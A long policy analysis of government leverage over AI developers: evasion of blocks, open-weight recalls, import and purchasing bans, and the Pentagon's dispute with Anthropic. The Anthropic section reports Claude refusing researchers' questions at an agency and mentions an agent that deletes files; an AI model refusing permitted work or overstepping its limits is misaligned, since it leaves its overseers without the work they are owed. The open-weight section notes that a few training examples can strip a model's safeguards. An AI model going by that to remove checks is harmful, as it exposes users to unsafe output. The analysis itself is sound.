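Zhang and colleagues also tested whether customers got the model they paid for. They compared patterns in the answers from 24 offerings at three of the services with those of the named models. Eleven offerings failed, and three more deviated substantially. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84 percent of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37 percent through the resellers. The test is probabilistic, and three services are too few to represent the whole market. Even so, some of what looks like leakage is probably use of a different model.

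This is a problem for a government that blocks a model to protect people. In the same tests, some resold versions scored nearly twice as high for harmful output as the official model, while others scored lower. A user who gets around the block may therefore end up with a model whose safeguards nobody has checked. Access is also unreliable, as four of the 17 services had closed by the time the team finished writing.

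The Chinese market is an imperfect guide to what would happen if a government blocked a foreign model. Anthropic is trying to shut Chinese customers out, whereas a developer whose model is blocked abroad may be happy to keep its customers there. But Qian describes the Chinese government as not especially motivated to stop its developers from using American models, and a government that had ordered a block would presumably try harder. It's hard to say which difference matters more.

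### Leaked use and leaked revenue

Leakage goes into the earlier formula as q, the share of the revenue from the blocked country that survives:

L = p × T × m × R × (1 − q) + S

The invented developer lost about $33 million from a one-month block. If it keeps 40 percent of that revenue because users get around the block, the loss falls to about $20 million. A demand that would cost $10 million to meet is still worth meeting, but one that would cost $25 million no longer is, unless S, the losses elsewhere, exceeds $5 million. S does not shrink, because customers and regulators in other countries can react whether or not people in the first country have VPNs.

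The q in the formula is leaked revenue, which can be much lower than leaked use. Suppose 40 percent of use continues but half of it comes from people who can no longer pay, perhaps because the developer rejects their local cards. Then q is only 0.2, and the developer loses about $27 million in revenue. It also pays for the computing used by the people who can't pay. The table assumes that serving the country normally costs the developer 40 percent of what it earns there, and that this cost varies with use.

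| One-month block | Revenue lost | Computing saved | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leakage | $33.3 million | $13.3 million | $20.0 million |
| 40% of use leaks, and all of it pays | $20.0 million | $8.0 million | $12.0 million |
| 40% leaks, and half of it pays | $26.7 million | $8.0 million | $18.7 million |
| 40% leaks, and none of it pays | $33.3 million | $8.0 million | $25.3 million |

When users get around a block without paying, the developer is worse off than if nobody evaded it. The developer can cut those users off, but then it is enforcing the sender's block at its own expense.

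The remaining pressure probably depends most on business customers. Many companies forbid VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks, as Kreitmeir and Raschky note, so an ordinary firm is likely to stop paying when a block begins. A multinational with a foreign subsidiary can keep paying full price, as Ant's staff accounts suggest. If a sender's economy depends on a few multinationals, the developer might therefore keep a larger share of its revenue there than of its use.

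### How Brazil reinforced its block of X

Brazil's 2024 dispute with X concerned a social network rather than an AI model, but the court acted against ways of getting around its block as well as against the company. Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court justice, had ordered X to remove certain accounts. X refused, and on 17 August it closed its Brazilian office. The next day the court froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet company, to enforce X's fines, according to Silicon UK's *Brazil Unfreezes Starlink, X Bank Accounts After Funds Transfer*. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Supreme Court Decision Lifting Blocking of Starlink and X Accounts* records that the court treated the two companies as a "de facto economic group" that was jointly liable.

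On 30 August Moraes ordered the suspension of X and, according to Firstpost, set a fine of about $9,000 a day for anyone who used a VPN to reach it. Starlink, an internet provider and X's sister company, could have let many users around the block. By 4 September it had reversed course and agreed to block X (Carvalho, 2024, *Elon Musk backs down in fight with Brazil*).

X took longer. In mid-September the court took R$18.35 million from the frozen bank accounts of X and Starlink and then lifted the freeze (JURIST, *Brazil justice unblocks X and Starlink bank accounts following R$18.35 M transfer*, 2024). X named a Brazilian representative and began blocking the user accounts only in late September. In early October it paid outstanding fines that it had "previously disdained" (Paraguassu, Romani and Araujo, *Musk’s X gets OK to resume service in Brazil*). The court let X return on 8 October,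 after 39 days. PPC Land puts the total fines at R$28.6 million, or about $5.2 million by the figure in Global Voices' *Brazil's Supreme Court lifts suspension of X after Musk backs down* (2024).

The freeze probably helped make Starlink comply, but it doesn't explain very well why X gave in. X defied the court for weeks after the freeze began and gave in after it ended. The court could have frozen the accounts again, and that threat may still have influenced X. The fines alone don't explain it either, because X didn't pay them until paying became a condition of its return.

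The block is the best explanation of why X gave in. It was still in force at the time, and the court had made X's return depend on compliance. DW's *Brazil allows Musk's X to resume services in country* (2024) calls Brazil one of X's biggest markets. X had about 22 million users there, and Firstpost reports that they mostly moved to the rival networks Threads and Bluesky. Some might never have come back, so each extra week threatened X with losses that would outlast the block.

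It is unclear how much difference the fine on VPN users made. It may have helped keep q low, but the rival networks were free and easy to join, and that alone could explain most of the effect. The fine also makes the free speech objection to blocks much stronger, since $9,000 a day is an extraordinary penalty for reading a social network. The United States later gave Brazil's treatment of American platforms as one reason for new tariffs on Brazil.

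Few AI developers have a sister company with money in the sender's banks. The developer of Grok is an exception because it now belongs to the same group as Starlink. For most others, a government would have to pursue a cloud host or distributor, and a court would find it harder to treat an independent company as part of the developer's group.

### Who gets through

Most users don't try to get around a block, particularly if they can easily find a rival chatbot. Those who do are not a random sample, because someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate, or help with a crime, has a stronger reason to try than someone who wants a recipe.

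Suppose a blocked country has a million users who all pay the same amount, and 10,000 of them misuse the product. If 80 percent of those 10,000 get around the block but only 10 percent of the others do, 10.7 percent of all users keep access. The invented developer still loses almost $30 million of the original $33 million, while misuse falls by only a fifth. The numbers are made up, but revenue will fall by a larger share than misuse whenever the people who misuse the product are determined enough to get around the block more often than other users.

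In that situation, the block may still give the developer a good reason to repair the model, and the repair would also apply to people who had evaded the block. Until then, the people in the faked images have little protection. A block gives more protection when the model harms its own casual users, for example by giving dangerous advice to a teenager who opened it for homework. Few of those users will bother to evade the block, so it protects most of them even if the developer never changes the model.

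## Models whose weights anyone can download

An order against an app or website doesn't stop people from running an open-weight model on other machines, because they can download its weights (its parameters). Chinese developers lead this field. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese open-weight language models by March 2026, compared with 723 million of American ones.

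### From one upload to many copies

A developer usually publishes a model by uploading its weights and a licence to Hugging Face, a website that hosts models. DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step, in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell it. Other people download the files and may upload them to other sites, such as the Chinese site ModelScope. Cloud companies keep their own copies.

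Few people can run the original R1 at home because its 671 billion parameters take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. Volunteers therefore compress large models by storing each parameter less precisely, and publish the compressed versions. Developers also use distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models, including one with 32 billion parameters. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, that model needs about 16 gigabytes and fits on a powerful home computer.

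Users can also retrain the weights to teach the model a specialist subject or to remove its safeguards. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough to remove a model's safeguards. According to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), people have already retrained many open-weight models to perform harmful tasks or to disable their safeguards. Companies with no tie to the developer also run the original or a modified version on their own servers and sell access to it.

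Suppose a government ordered DeepSeek to recall R1. DeepSeek could delete its own upload, but it doesn't know who has copies and can't delete or repair them remotely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that nobody can roll back every copy of a published model and that the developer can't guarantee users will install a fix. The government could also order Hugging Face to remove R1. Hugging Face could easily find exact copies, but compressed or retrained versions would be harder to find because they are different files, perhaps with different names.

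Researchers are developing watermarks for a model's output and fingerprints for tracing a modified version back to its source. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says both are harder to maintain in open-weight models than in hosted ones. Even a reliable fingerprint would only identify a copy, and someone would still have to find the machine running it and shut it down.

### DeepSeek's models after the app restrictions

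Italy issued an order against DeepSeek's app ten days after R1 came out, and South Korea suspended new downloads of the app less than four weeks after the release. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, found that traffic to DeepSeek's website fell in the few months after R1's release. But over the same period, use of R1 and its predecessor V3 on other companies' servers grew nearly twentyfold.

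Lambert and Brand's data come partly from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts. In June 2025, R1 and V3 accounted for up to 75.6 percent of the text that OpenRouter handled for the ten most used open models. By January 2026, their share had fallen to 31.1 percent, and a new open model from Xiaomi had 27.2 percent. Competition from other open models is a more likely reason for the decline than government restrictions.

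National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* cites a US government finding that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025. Lambert and Brand put the total at 128.2 million by January 2026. By 23 May, people had downloaded R1 24.8 million times and the 32-billion-parameter distilled model 24.7 million times. A recall order that named only R1 might not cover the distilled model.

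Retrained versions matter less in DeepSeek's case. In February 2026, 70 percent of new derivatives on Hugging Face were based on Chinese models, but Alibaba's Qwen family alone accounted for 69 percent. DeepSeek's share was therefore one or two percent at most.

*deepseek 128 days* (2025), a summary of SemiAnalysis's article, attributes users' move to other hosts to DeepSeek's own service, which was slow to start answering and could take in less text at once. The figures don't show that the restrictions drove the move, because they are worldwide, R1 was new, and only some countries had restricted the app. But customers who change hosts for faster answers will probably also do so when a government blocks the app.

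If a government blocks a developer's service, people can still run its downloadable models on another host. Whether this defeats the purpose of the block depends on whether the problem is the service or the model. Italy and South Korea objected mainly to how DeepSeek handled personal data. Someone who runs R1 at home or on a European company's servers need not send DeepSeek any data, so switching hosts may solve the privacy problem. But if the model itself gives dangerous advice, it can give the same advice on the new host, possibly with fewer filters.

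Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, including those from automated software tests that repeatedly fetch the same small model. But a company that downloads a model once and serves a million customers may count as a single download. The counts omit downloads from ModelScope and the copies that cloud companies store. Lambert and Brand's count of derivatives leaves out versions that people have repackaged for home computers. Xiaomi's model gained its share on OpenRouter without a matching rise in downloads.

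*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures use more directly, through the models researchers name in their papers. Among papers that used a single family of models, Chinese models made up 60.5 percent of open-weight use. This supports the general pattern in downloads, but researchers are not typical users, and neither source shows how many people in Italy or South Korea were using R1.

### What pressure can still reach

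A government can still put pressure on the developer's business, on its next model, and on the companies that distribute or run copies.

| Pressure on | Effect on the developer | Protection for users | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| App and paid service | Lost sales, often small | Covers faults in the service, not in the weights | Customers have to change hosts |
| Financing | Large if it needs new money | None for now | Investors lose money |
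| Cloud and chip suppliers | Slower, costlier training | None against existing copies | Suppliers lose business |
| Next release | Delay or extra testing | Good, if tests find the fault in time | Researchers and firms wait |
| Large hosting platforms | Less publicity, little lost revenue | Casual users find fewer unsafe copies | Platforms have to check uploads |
| Businesses that deploy copies | Little direct loss | Good for those businesses' customers | Businesses pay for testing or replacement |

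Restricting sales puts little pressure on a company that gives its main product away. Z.ai, the Beijing developer of the GLM models, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). If a country that accounts for 2 percent of that revenue blocked Z.ai's service for a month, the company would lose about $175,000.

Z.ai's investors have far more at stake. The company was worth $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and $65 billion by 17 July, more than 600 times its 2025 revenue. A 1 percent fall in the share price would cost shareholders $650 million. It would also affect Z.ai, which was planning to raise money through a second listing in Shanghai, because a lower price would mean less money for training. A foreign government could forbid its own investors to buy the shares, though it couldn't stop the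 listing.

Cloud contracts are another possible target. Z.ai offers its models through Amazon Web Services, as The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports, so an American order could cut off whatever Z.ai earns there. But Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model under the MIT licence, which allows a host to run the model without paying Z.ai. An order against such a host would hurt the host and its customers but might not reduce Z.ai's income.

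Computing power matters more for the next model. On 16 November 2026 the United States restricted remote access to advanced American chips, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). Chinese companies had been renting these chips in Southeast Asian data centres. In *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*, Pak (2026) quotes the economist Haishi Li, who expects the rule to slow Chinese AI firms but also to give Chinese chipmakers their whole home market. The rule is meant to hold back Chinese AI in general, and it gives developers no reason to make their models safer because they lose access to the chips whether or not their models are safe.

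Hosting platforms are easier to find than individual users, but checking all their models is a large job. Gomes notes that Hugging Face had more than two million public models by 2025. Removing a dangerous version would probably stop many casual users, who would pick another model there instead. Someone who wants a model without safeguards is more likely to search other sites.

Businesses that deploy copies are probably the best target for a government that mainly wants to protect people. A bank that builds a chatbot on R1 can test it, add filters or switch to another model. It also has a reason to, because the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive can make companies that deploy modified models liable for the harm those models cause, as Gomes points out. This pressure hardly affects the developer, except through lost popularity, and it doesn't affect people who run a model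 privately.

### The argument that restrictions backfire

Gomes argues that restricting open models can make AI less safe if people have no supervised alternative. He expects some users to turn to informal channels, some to depend more on foreign cloud companies, and some to move to providers outside Western regulation. Regulators would then see less of what people do with AI, and the few companies and governments that control the largest data centres would gain power. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the graphics chips that AI models need. For many other countries, a small model that runs on ordinary servers may be the only kind they can control.

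That dependence can be risky. In June 2026, the US government cut off foreign customers' access to two Anthropic models. In Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, also points to a commercial motive, saying that American AI companies would have little reason to lobby against open-weight models unless they saw them as serious competition.

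Gomes's evidence for displacement is less direct. He cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned public AI tools. He also cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Both examples show that people get around restrictions, but neither involves published weights or shows that the restrictions led to more harm than having none would have.

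He also points out that hosted models, not only open ones, are vulnerable to tampering. Researchers undid the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own retraining service, using ten training examples and spending less than $0.20. But OpenAI can inspect the training examples, close an account or withdraw the service, and the publisher of a downloaded model can do none of these.

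Gomes would rather build checks into the chips that run models, so that wide access and supervision could coexist. Governments can't rely on that yet, partly because so many existing chips lack such checks.

### Pressure before release

Pressure is most useful before publication, while the developer can still change the model or keep it on its own servers. No later order can undo the publication of a dangerous model, whereas delaying a safe one by a month only makes users wait that long. Gomes's objection is also weaker before publication because nobody depends on the model yet, although some users may choose a rival open model instead.

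Open release can be restricted without being banned. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of access, with wider release for models that developers have shown to be safe. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a broad consensus that open release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning how much it raises or lowers a danger compared with closed models and other existing technologies.

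The marginal risk depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026). In July, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 comparable overall to an American model about six months older. The Decoder reports that AISI estimates the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

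The gap varies by task. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat the leading American models in a test of web page coding in July 2026, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the best recent models at hacking. Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that UK AISI found a larger gap in simulations of a complete attack, which requires a model to chain many steps together, than in narrower hacking tests.

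Dangerous abilities are likely to appear in hosted models several months before open models match them, which gives governments some time to test for these abilities, repair vulnerable systems and set conditions. But if one open developer withholds a model, another may publish a similar one soon afterwards, so pressure on a single company may delay open access to a dangerous ability by only a few months. AISI warns that open models' growing hacking abilities still create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

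Kimi K3 shows how little time there can be to intervene before a model's weights are published. Moonshot opened its hosted version on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes tested the model within those 11 days, but neither could have ordered a Chinese company to wait if they had found something alarming.

On 16 October, China's government proposed export licences for the weights of leading models, including those with at least two trillion parameters, a size that Kimi K3 exceeds. The controls would not cover weights already in the public domain, and new open releases would qualify for automatic licences, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, asks whether these licences will be just paperwork or a new way to control open releases. The rules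 were still a proposal in early December, though developers already had to register exports of the listed technologies. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that exempting anything already public gives developers a reason to release their largest models before the rules become final.

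## Bans on imports and on government purchasing

Language models are downloaded or run on foreign servers, so customs officers can't stop them at a port. An import ban on software therefore has to prohibit business dealings. A government can forbid shops and resellers to sell the product, or forbid the supplier to send updates, so that existing copies become outdated. It can forbid all transactions with the supplier, which also restricts banks and cloud hosts. Or it can ban goods that contain the supplier's software, which means that a carmaker, for example, has to check for that software in the parts it buys.

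### The Commerce Department's power over foreign technology

The United States has used all of these. Its main legal basis is Executive Order 13873, which President Trump signed in May 2019. The order lets the Commerce Department prohibit transactions in information and communications technology or attach conditions to them. To do either, the department must show that the technology comes from a company that a "foreign adversary" owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. The department's list of adversaries includes China and Russia. It must also show that the transaction poses an undue risk of sabotage or of catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure or the digital economy, or an unacceptable risk to national security or the safety of Americans.

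The last of those risks is broad enough to cover a dangerous AI model. But the department can't use this power against a French or Canadian model, however dangerous, and it can ban a Russian product without showing that the product has hurt anyone.

On 20 June 2024, the US Commerce Department banned the antivirus software of Kaspersky, a Russian company. Antivirus software can read and delete almost anything on a computer, and the department reasoned that the Russian government could order Kaspersky to misuse that access or withhold updates. Kaspersky replied that the concerns were theoretical and offered to let outsiders verify its products, but the department decided that no safeguard would be enough.

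From 20 July, Kaspersky could not sign new agreements with American customers. From 29 September, it could not send updates to software already on their computers, and other companies could not resell Kaspersky's software or build it into their own products. Existing users could legally keep the software, though the department urged them to switch. Kaspersky closed its American business, and in September it replaced its software on many customers' computers with another company's product, UltraAV. Some customers complained that they had not expected the change.

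The ban on Kaspersky gave the company no way to regain the market by changing its conduct, so it was protective rather than coercive. It worked partly because antivirus software is nearly useless without updates. A downloaded language model keeps working for years without them, so an update ban would do much less to make its users switch. Users of a hosted model have no copy to keep, so the same ban would block the service.

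The connected-vehicle rule of January 2025 covers a whole class of goods. It bars the import or sale of cars whose communications or automated-driving software comes from a company with a sufficient link to China or Russia, beginning with model year 2027. The ban on communications hardware begins with model year 2030. Manufacturers under Chinese or Russian control may not sell connected cars in the United States, even if they build them there. Older cars may stay on the road. Carmakers may also keep software that existed before 17 March 2026 if no company with such a link has maintained or altered it since. They must declare each year that they comply and keep records that support the declaration.

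The department would face a legal obstacle if it tried to ban an AI model in this way. The statute that gives it this power bars the president from restricting the import of "informational materials", such as films and publications. In 2020, federal judges blocked the department's restrictions on TikTok partly for that reason. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answers, and perhaps a model's published weights, are also informational materials, but it is unclear whether a court would agree.

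### AI inside other products

It's easier to ban goods by where they were made than by the AI inside them. The Week's *AI* cites a Reuters report that the White House banned Chinese-made humanoid and four-legged robots in the summer of 2026. Inspectors can usually tell where a robot was built. But a ban on Chinese-made robots would not by itself stop an American company from selling a robot that runs on Alibaba's Qwen.

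A product can depend on a foreign model in several ways, which leave very different evidence.

| Link to the foreign model | What a seller could show | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The product sends requests to it | Network traffic, server records, contracts and bills | Whether an intermediary passes requests on; what happens after the inspection |
| The product contains a retrained copy | The weights themselves, and records of how the seller trained them | Whether the weights or records are genuine; whether training used another model's answers |
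| Engineers used it to design the product | Software licences, staff statements, logs of approved tools | Whether anyone used it on a private account |

An inspector who watches a smart speaker's traffic may see it contact only the seller's server in Ohio, but that server may pass users' questions to a model in China. The seller could let an auditor examine the server, then change the connection the next day without touching the speaker. Convincing proof of where the questions go would require repeated audits and cooperation from the seller's suppliers.

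An inspector who gets the weights can usually identify a retrained copy by comparing them with the original's, because ordinary retraining changes the weights only slightly. Distillation is much harder to detect because the new model has its own weights. The inspector then has to rely on training records, which a dishonest seller can leave incomplete.

Many sellers may have a Chinese model somewhere in their products, and some may not know it. National Law Review puts Qwen's share of new derivative models on Hugging Face at roughly 40 percent, while Lambert and Brand counted 69 percent for February 2026.

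Using a Chinese model to design a product leaves almost no trace, since code written with Qwen's help looks like any other code. The seller can describe its policy but can't prove that everyone followed it. The Commerce Department's test probably doesn't cover this case anyway, because it depends on which company designed the product, and an American firm whose engineers consult a Chinese model is still the designer.

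Whether a ban covers an open-weight model can depend on how the rule defines open-source software. The connected-vehicle rule exempts open-source software if people can obtain, study, change and share all of its human-readable source code, unless a company has modified the software for proprietary purposes and kept the changes private. Published weights are not human-readable, and few open-weight developers publish everything they used in training. A carmaker that retrained Qwen and kept the result private would have a weak claim to the exemption. A rule written for AI would have to specify whether "Chinese" refers to the original weights, the retrained version or the company running the model.

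### DeepSeek on government devices

Banning a product from government purchasing avoids much of this difficulty because a government can set rules for its own equipment without first proving anything about the supplier. After DeepSeek's app became popular in January 2025, Taiwan, Australia, several South Korean ministries, and American states including Texas and New York barred it from official devices. Australia's order of 4 February required federal bodies to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from their systems and prevent their use.

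Officials mostly worried about data going to China, and these bans address that risk quickly. An administrator can delete an app from thousands of managed phones and block the website on the office network. The bans don't cover an official's private phone, and they may miss a contractor's product that uses DeepSeek's model. They also cost DeepSeek almost nothing directly, because its app was free. None of the bans set conditions that DeepSeek could meet to have them lifted, so they gave it little incentive to change.

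### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

In 2026, the Pentagon imposed a much stronger purchasing exclusion on an American company, Anthropic, in a dispute about permitted uses rather than an unsafe release. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon then wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

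After talks collapsed, Trump ordered federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, and on 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth determined that the company was a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon had formally told the company of this decision by 5 March, according to a defence official quoted in Bloomberg's *Pentagon Notifies Anthropic It’s Deemed Firm a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Governments normally use such labels for suppliers with links to foreign adversaries.

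Anthropic and the Pentagon describe their disagreement differently. *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. He argued that because the Pentagon's suppliers develop weapons, a model they can't use for that work is a supply chain risk. In court, the government also said that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation.

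Anthropic called the designation intimidation of an American company that had negotiated in good faith over two narrow uses, and said that no punishment would change its position on those uses. Hegseth had implied that anyone who did business with the military would have to stop doing business with Anthropic. Anthropic disputed this, saying that the law could affect only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, and that the law required the least restrictive means of protecting the supply chain.

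Anthropic has a point that the Pentagon could have bought from another supplier, without a designation, if it disliked Anthropic's terms. The designation also gave the Pentagon control over the tools that other companies use when they work for it. The Pentagon would answer that changing its own purchases would not help if a missile maker depends on a model that may refuse the work.

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains why the difference between the statutes was important. 10 U.S.C. § 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or manipulate a product or add unwanted functions to it.

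In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under the first statute and issued a permanent injunction. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation unlawful retaliation. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy on AI safety.

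The appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The dissenting judge thought that FASCSA required malicious intent, as the other statute did. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that Anthropic had resolved the refusals and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the Pentagon's version of Claude after deployment. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

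That reasoning could apply to almost any AI supplier, because every developer trains its model and most send updates. It would also make FASCSA fairly easy to use after an unsafe release. If a model can be a supply-chain risk because of its refusals, without any hostile intent, so can an agent that deletes files or breaks into other computers. But such broad reasoning also lets officials punish a developer for its safeguards. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, says the sanctions signalled that companies must comply with the government's wishes or face similar treatment.

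The surviving designation is narrower than Hegseth's first threat but still awkward for contractors. According to Mondaq, they have no duty to remove Claude or certify that they don't use it until a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing. The Pentagon had already sent some of them requests for such certificates and had set itself a deadline of 30 September to end its dealings with Anthropic. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat the order as an active requirement and look for indirect uses of Claude. This brings back the tracing problem, because a contractor may know which chatbot its staff use but not which model its payroll software uses.

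Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed three major rulings in the executive's favor since 2018. The same day, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk.

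The exclusion has changed the Pentagon's buying more than Anthropic's conduct. By mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models, according to Fortune (2026). In November, more than eight months after the designation, Michael said the Pentagon no longer used Claude for war or supply-chain work, but he was still complaining about the same terms of use.

### American measures against Chinese models

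American officials have also looked for ways to discourage private companies from using Chinese models without banning them outright. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, reports several plans from 2025, all blocked by officials who wanted light regulation. The release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived the effort. SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. The White House also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model.

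| Measure | Effect | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List entry | Exporters need a licence to send American technology to the developer | Committee approved DeepSeek's entry in 2025, but the administration held off; talks about Moonshot were preliminary in July 2026 |
| Treasury sanctions | Americans may not deal with the developer | Bessent threatened them in July 2026; the administration then backed off |
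| Liability order | American firms may host Chinese models only if they guarantee security and accept liability for breaches | White House considered it in 2025, then dropped it |
| Supply-chain rules | Commerce Department restricts Chinese open models under its technology powers | Officials circulated a draft in summer 2025, then dropped it |
| Remote computing rule | Data centres need a licence to give Chinese firms large amounts of advanced computing | In force since 19 November 2026 |

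The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* reports the unused approval to add DeepSeek to the Entity List, and Schwartz's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* reports the talks about Moonshot. The list mainly controls what Americans send to a company, although Axios describes an entry as effectively cutting off American access. Downloading DeepSeek's weights sends the company nothing, but a firm that sent controlled technical data to DeepSeek's servers would be taking a legal risk. A cautious bank might also avoid a blacklisted developer altogether, even when the law allowed it to use the weights.

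The liability order would probably have discouraged more companies. No host can guarantee that a model with billions of parameters has no hidden flaw, so careful hosts would have stopped offering Chinese models. Most of the cost would have fallen on American hosts and their customers, not on the developers.

The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* quotes Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, describing the general approach: "You just create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off." Ball warned against frightening the big cloud companies, because startups would then move to less reputable hosts. OpenAI sells rival models, so he is not neutral, but his prediction about startups is plausible.

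Supporters of restrictions cite possible hidden backdoors in Chinese models and the theft of American technology, while opponents think the restrictions would protect American incumbents. The Straits Times' *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) reports that 179 startups signed a letter calling restrictions "a tax on intelligence". The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, citing the New York Times, reports that officials also considered barring American cloud companies from doing business with Chinese makers of open models, but backed away after executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta objected. Both sides have large commercial interests, so their claims about security need independent evidence.

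Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the White House's framework for testing new models was voluntary and did not restrict open models after release, and that officials were still negotiating separately over Chinese models.

Of the measures in the table, only the remote computing rule is in force, and it restricts supply, not purchases. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the rule applies to data centres serving companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a source who said the rule could delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5, originally due in November, until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Some data centres have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission to continue, so the full effect isn't visible yet.

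### Lost contracts and worried customers

Government customers are often a tiny part of a software company's business. Anthropic told investors that government contracts brought in less than 1 percent of its revenue, according to *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, a Reuters report carried by Mint, so m in the earlier formula is below 0.01. A designation can therefore put serious pressure on Anthropic only through S, the losses elsewhere. If government sales are 1 percent of revenue, S exceeds the direct loss once other customers cut their spending by slightly more than 1 percent.

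Kaspersky's experience suggests that a ban on government purchases can also reduce a company's private sales. When the American government ordered its agencies to remove Kaspersky's software in September 2017, the company said its federal licences were worth less than $54,000, about 0.03 percent of its American subsidiary's yearly sales. But the retailer Best Buy had stopped selling the software days earlier, and Kaspersky's North American sales fell by 8 percent that year while its worldwide revenue grew. The private loss was probably hundreds of times larger than the federal one. The order doesn't explain all of the private loss, because newspapers were also reporting that Russian spies had exploited the software.

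Anthropic warned in its filing that the government's actions could drive away commercial customers and partners, though some customers may have preferred a supplier that refused the Pentagon. Investors did not seem very worried. The company listed its shares on 19 November at a value of almost $2 trillion, with the designation still in force. The shares closed that day at $97.17, above the offer price of $83. They traded about 10 percent lower before the market opened the next day, around the time of Michael's interview, but they had already been falling from a first-day high of $115.10.

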